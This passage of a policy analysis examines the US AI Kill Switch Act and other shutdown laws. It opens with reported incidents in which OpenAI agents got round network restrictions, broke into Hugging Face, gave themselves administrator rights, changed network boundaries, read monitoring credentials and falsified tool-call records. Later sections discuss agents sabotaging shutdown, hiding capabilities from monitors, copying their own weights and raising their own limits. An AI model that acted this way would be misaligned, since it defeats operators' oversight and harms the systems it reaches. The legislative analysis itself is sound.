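Neither report describes an agent rewriting its own instructions or raising its own budget. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents mostly got around their constraints without changing them. Their instructions still told them to use only the intended weakness in the target software, and the ban on direct internet access was still in force while they used another route.

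Elsewhere, agents did change controls. In June they created administrator accounts on the package server and altered its configuration. On 19 July they set up new network entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI concluded that it must prevent programs from "modifying their own network boundaries". Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls whose records the agents had falsified. Every case they found was a small test, but such falsification means that a log an agent can alter is unreliable evidence of what the agent did.

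Preventing an agent from changing its restrictions and preventing it from getting around them require different measures. Locking a settings file stops an agent from editing it but does not close a second route to the internet. If OpenAI had compared its network rules with an approved copy on 9 July, it could have found them unchanged while agents were online. A company has to keep administrator rights and keys away from the agent to prevent changes to the rules, and check everything the agent can reach, including shared services, to close other routes.

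Getting around one limit gave the agents the means to change others. They did not control the package server when the tests began, but they did once they had administrator rights. The secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert that day. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials.

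## The AI Kill Switch Act and other laws on emergency shutdown

On 23 July 2026, ten days after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require large AI companies to keep a way to shut down their systems and would let the federal government order a shutdown. Lieu's office published a version of the text dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

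### Which systems and companies it covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour for each processor, $100 million buys 50 million processor-hours, or 25,000 processors running for about 12 weeks. If the price fell to $1, a developer could use twice as much computing before the bill applied.

The company must also operate the system (or a product that includes it), offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. These duties would therefore fall on the companies that supply the most widely used models, and not on a retailer that only runs an agent for its own billing.

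The revenue test could leave out the newest systems. A model launched in March 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so if each model counts as a separate system, its developer would have no duties for it until 2028. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

### What a company must be able to do

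DHS would have to make rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning that the model no longer produces output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk
- shut the system down

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says companies would also have to be able to "throttle" their systems. The news agency Anadolu lists reducing computing power and disabling individual functions among the required abilities. However, the bill itself only requires DHS to consider mandating these measures when it writes its rules, so DHS could decide against them.

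All four abilities apply on the model provider's side. They would cut the retailer's billing agent off from its model, but a script the agent had already started could keep charging customers, and the agent's keys would still work.

The bill also doesn't say how fast a stop has to be. OpenAI says its internal switch takes at most 35 seconds, but a company that needed two days might also comply unless DHS's rules set a limit. The bill doesn't require regular tests either. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, which could excuse a switch that fails in an emergency.

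The timetable is also awkward, because DHS's binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, but its voluntary standards for how to shut a system down are not due until day 180.

### How an emergency order would work

The secretary of homeland security would issue orders through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

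- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

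Concealment is an odd trigger because it works only if someone detects the concealment. FindLaw asks how anyone will know if models become very good at hiding what they can do.

An order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Lieu's office describes this as a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The text lists such a scale, including moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but only among the things DHS must consider when writing its rules. The secretary would therefore not have to try the mildest measure first.

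The government would have no shutdown switch of its own, as Anadolu points out. The company would carry out the order "as soon as practicable". It would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means.

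A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force during this process, which could take a week. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers no right to appeal and sets no expiry date for orders.

Companies must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is too slow to guide an emergency stop. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even if the bill had been in force and had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report the attack.

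The fines are up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Disobeying a shutdown order might still be cheaper than obeying it, because a company that earns $20 billion a year from one system would lose about $55 million a day in a full shutdown. DHS can also refer a case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order. A court order would be harder than a fine to treat as a business expense.

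### When a system alters its own restrictions

The bill's examples of loss-of-control scenarios include a system "altering operational rules or safety restrictions without the authorization" of its developer or operator. This is constraint modification, and the clause can be read in two ways.

Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on a covered model and raises its own $2,000 budget because customers are waiting. It has altered a restriction without authorisation, and the bill lists altered restrictions as an example of a loss-of-control scenario. But the bill defines such a scenario as the pursuit of an unintended goal, and the agent's goal was to pay refunds, as the shop wanted. The developer could therefore argue that there was no loss of control. DHS could reply that Congress wouldn't have listed altered restrictions unless altering one was enough by itself.

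The narrow reading would exclude many relevant cases. An agent that changes a limit to finish its assigned task, as the AI Scientist tried to do with its time limit, is still pursuing the goal it was given.

The broad reading covers too much. The thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million apply only to the second kind of incident, so a loss-of-control scenario needs no minimum harm. A coding agent that added one command to its list of permitted commands, on one laptop, could then cause a covered incident. If a company ran 10 million sessions a day and this happened in one of every 100,000, it would have to report 100 incidents a day if it knew about them. Often it wouldn't know, because the edited file is on a customer's computer.

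It may also be hard to say what counts as authorisation. A Claude Code user who answers "Yes, and don't ask again" has approved the new permission. It is less clear whether an operator who lets an agent write to a whole folder has authorised it to change a rule stored there.

Under either reading, the clause applies only after the restriction has changed. The bill doesn't require companies to keep the shutdown mechanism where the AI system can't alter it. This may matter little for an agent on a customer's laptop, because it normally can't reach the provider's servers. It matters more for agents that work inside the developer's own network, where OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights in July. DHS could require this separation in its rules, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

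### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face incident?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems that the break-in exposed. But a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Anadolu therefore describes the incident as a warning about what such systems could do, but not necessarily one that would have activated the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists the question among the things to watch as Congress considers the bill.

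The exclusion arguably wouldn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, they were no longer in a controlled environment, and the break-in wasn't simulated.

OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Red-teaming is structured testing that meets those conditions, so "other" structured testing presumably includes tests that don't meet them, such as one whose environment turns out not to be controlled. On the wording alone, OpenAI's argument seems stronger.

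A second obstacle is that most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. A company that qualifies through a released model arguably has duties for all its large models, since the bill refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". But the revenue test counts income from "such technology", and an unreleased model has none.

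Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to find it before release, and without the exclusion they would have a reason to test less, because every attempt at sabotage in a test would count as an incident. Congress could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and remove it once a system reaches someone else's computers. The bill would then cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not a model that disables a dummy off switch in a laboratory.

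Even with that change, a federal order would have come too late to prevent the break-in, though it might have sped up OpenAI's search for the remaining versions of its research model.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In the sponsors' other example, the government did get models withdrawn. According to Lieu's office, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department shut them down under an export law, which the office considers poorly suited to the purpose. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the incident to 12 June. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days.

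"Shut down" is the sponsors' description. Export laws control who may receive a technology, particularly abroad, and are not designed for switching off a service. A restriction on foreign users can still amount to a shutdown if the company cannot reliably tell them from other users.

The case weakens the claim that Washington has no means of stopping a model, but it supports the complaint that the existing means are poorly suited to the task. It also shows a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. Commerce acted because of what the models could do, whereas the bill would let DHS issue an order only after one of four kinds of covered incident, and a dangerous capability is not among them. The bill would therefore not have authorised an order to withdraw Fable 5 unless a covered incident had also occurred.

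Eighteen days is a long time for customers. If the retailer had built its billing agent on Fable 5, it could have moved the agent to another model but would have had to test it again, since a prompt that works with one model may fail with another. A customer that had already tested a second model could switch within hours. The model's return also shows that withdrawing a hosted model, unlike deleting it, can be reversed. An order under the bill would also preserve the weights.

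The withdrawal affected customers who used the model for ordinary work as well as anyone who might have used it for hacking. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, which would be much less disruptive if they could identify the dangerous users.

### The arguments over a government shutdown power

Lieu's office argues that developers of powerful models currently have no duty to keep a working way to intervene. The state laws described in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) don't clearly impose such a duty. California and New York require safety disclosures and incident reports, and Illinois adds independent annual audits from 2028, but the article doesn't mention any requirement that developers be able to shut a system down.

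A duty to maintain the ability to shut down a model would give companies a reason to keep an inventory of its versions before an emergency. OpenAI's experience suggests that this would be useful even for a company that hosts its own model and can presumably stop serving it. In July, OpenAI had every reason to stop its research model and full access to its own machines, but it still took days to find every version.

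The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the poll was about that requirement, so it is little evidence of support for letting the government order a shutdown, which is the more disputed half of the bill.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects to that half in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and the July incident supports this point. He thinks the government is far more likely to use the power wrongly or create unforeseen problems.

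The bill has some safeguards against misuse. The secretary must identify an incident, consult two other officials, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress, and a court can review the decision. But the loss-of-control trigger is broad, and an order takes effect before any review. An administration in a dispute with an AI company could use a minor incident to pressure the company. This would be harder if the bill set a minimum level of harm for every kind of incident and made orders lapse after a few days unless a court extended them.

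The government might also fail to use the power when it should, since the secretary is allowed but not required to issue an order. In September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A secretary who shared that view might wait too long.

Thierer also worries that a federal requirement would become "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what it requires instead of competing to be safer. That is a real risk with a rule that sets no stop time and requires no tests, because a weak switch satisfies it as well as an excellent one. But this risk is a better reason for a stricter rule than for no rule, since companies without any duty can do even less.

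TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to a more immediate concern for businesses that depend on a model, which is business continuity. If a hospital's scheduling and a bank's fraud checks run on the same model, one order could stop both, even if both were working properly. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but the section on emergency orders requires only that the order be proportionate to the incident. The secretary could therefore focus on the danger from the model and give too little weight to the harm from shutting it down.

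The power is weakest against copies outside the operator's control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop anyone with suitable hardware from running the model. When Lieu urged Congress to act in August, he spoke of "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). The bill doesn't exempt open models, although it directs DHS to consider how a developer makes its weights available. If DHS required companies to be able to stop every copy, those it covered could not lawfully publish weights, but if it required control only of a company's own servers, an attacker could still use a downloaded copy.

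Stolen weights raise the same difficulty. The bill rightly counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of loss of control, because a system that has copied itself elsewhere may keep running after its developer has obeyed a shutdown order.

### Where the bill stands

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the bill before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill.

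His chances may be better in the new Congress. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber, and they will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. But the bill will compete with several others for time, and committee leaders already disagree about who should handle AI.

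### Other bills and laws

Other proposals give different people the power to stop a system. None clearly requires the control to be out of the AI system's reach.

| Law or proposal | Who could stop the system | Must the system be unable to alter the control? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, by choice or on DHS's order | No, though altering a restriction may trigger an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | No such condition reported |
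| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agent is in | Depends on the standards NIST writes |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | No such condition reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not applicable, because it bans the system | It bans systems able to subvert shutdown commands |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | No |

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch and let the companies decide whether to use it. That avoids the government misuse Thierer fears, but it relies on a company to stop its own product when stopping is expensive. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence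 risks* (News, 2026) reports Paul's concern that the mandate was too open-ended and might oblige doctors to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's thresholds for computing and revenue would exclude most such software, but a prescription tool that ran on a covered model would still stop working if DHS had that model shut down.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, instead focuses on the organisations where agents run. Gottheimer's office argues in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most of these organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are in their systems, who built them or what they can access. The bill directs NIST to develop standards and best practices for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*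 (2026). WLRN reports that these would cover how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The standards would help identify the faulty agent, which is the first step in the retailer's example and one the AI Kill Switch Act largely leaves to others. The bill is also a natural place for a rule on external control, because an organisation decides what its agents can write to.

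The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. One advantage over Lieu's bill is that the secretary could act before an incident. Another is that the power covers development, so it might apply to an unreleased model in testing. The drawback is that officials would have more discretion, since they would have to judge a risk rather than establish that something had happened. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal AI charters would go further and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

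Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit systems capable of subverting shutdown commands, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*. This proposal comes closest to addressing whether a system can alter its own control, but it treats that ability as a property of the system alone, when it also depends on where the switch is. The same model might easily disable a switch in a file it can edit but be unable to disable one on a separate machine. A regulator applying the ban would have to specify which switch the model must be unable to disable.

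The EU already has a law requiring a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or electricity supply. Under Article 14 of its AI Act (2024), the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

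The "safe state" requirement improves on the American bill, which doesn't specify what condition a system should be in after it stops. For an agent that controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, a safe halt has to leave the cooling on. But Article 14 doesn't require that the system be unable to interfere with the stop button. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use or performance, but an agent that edits its own settings is not obviously a third party.
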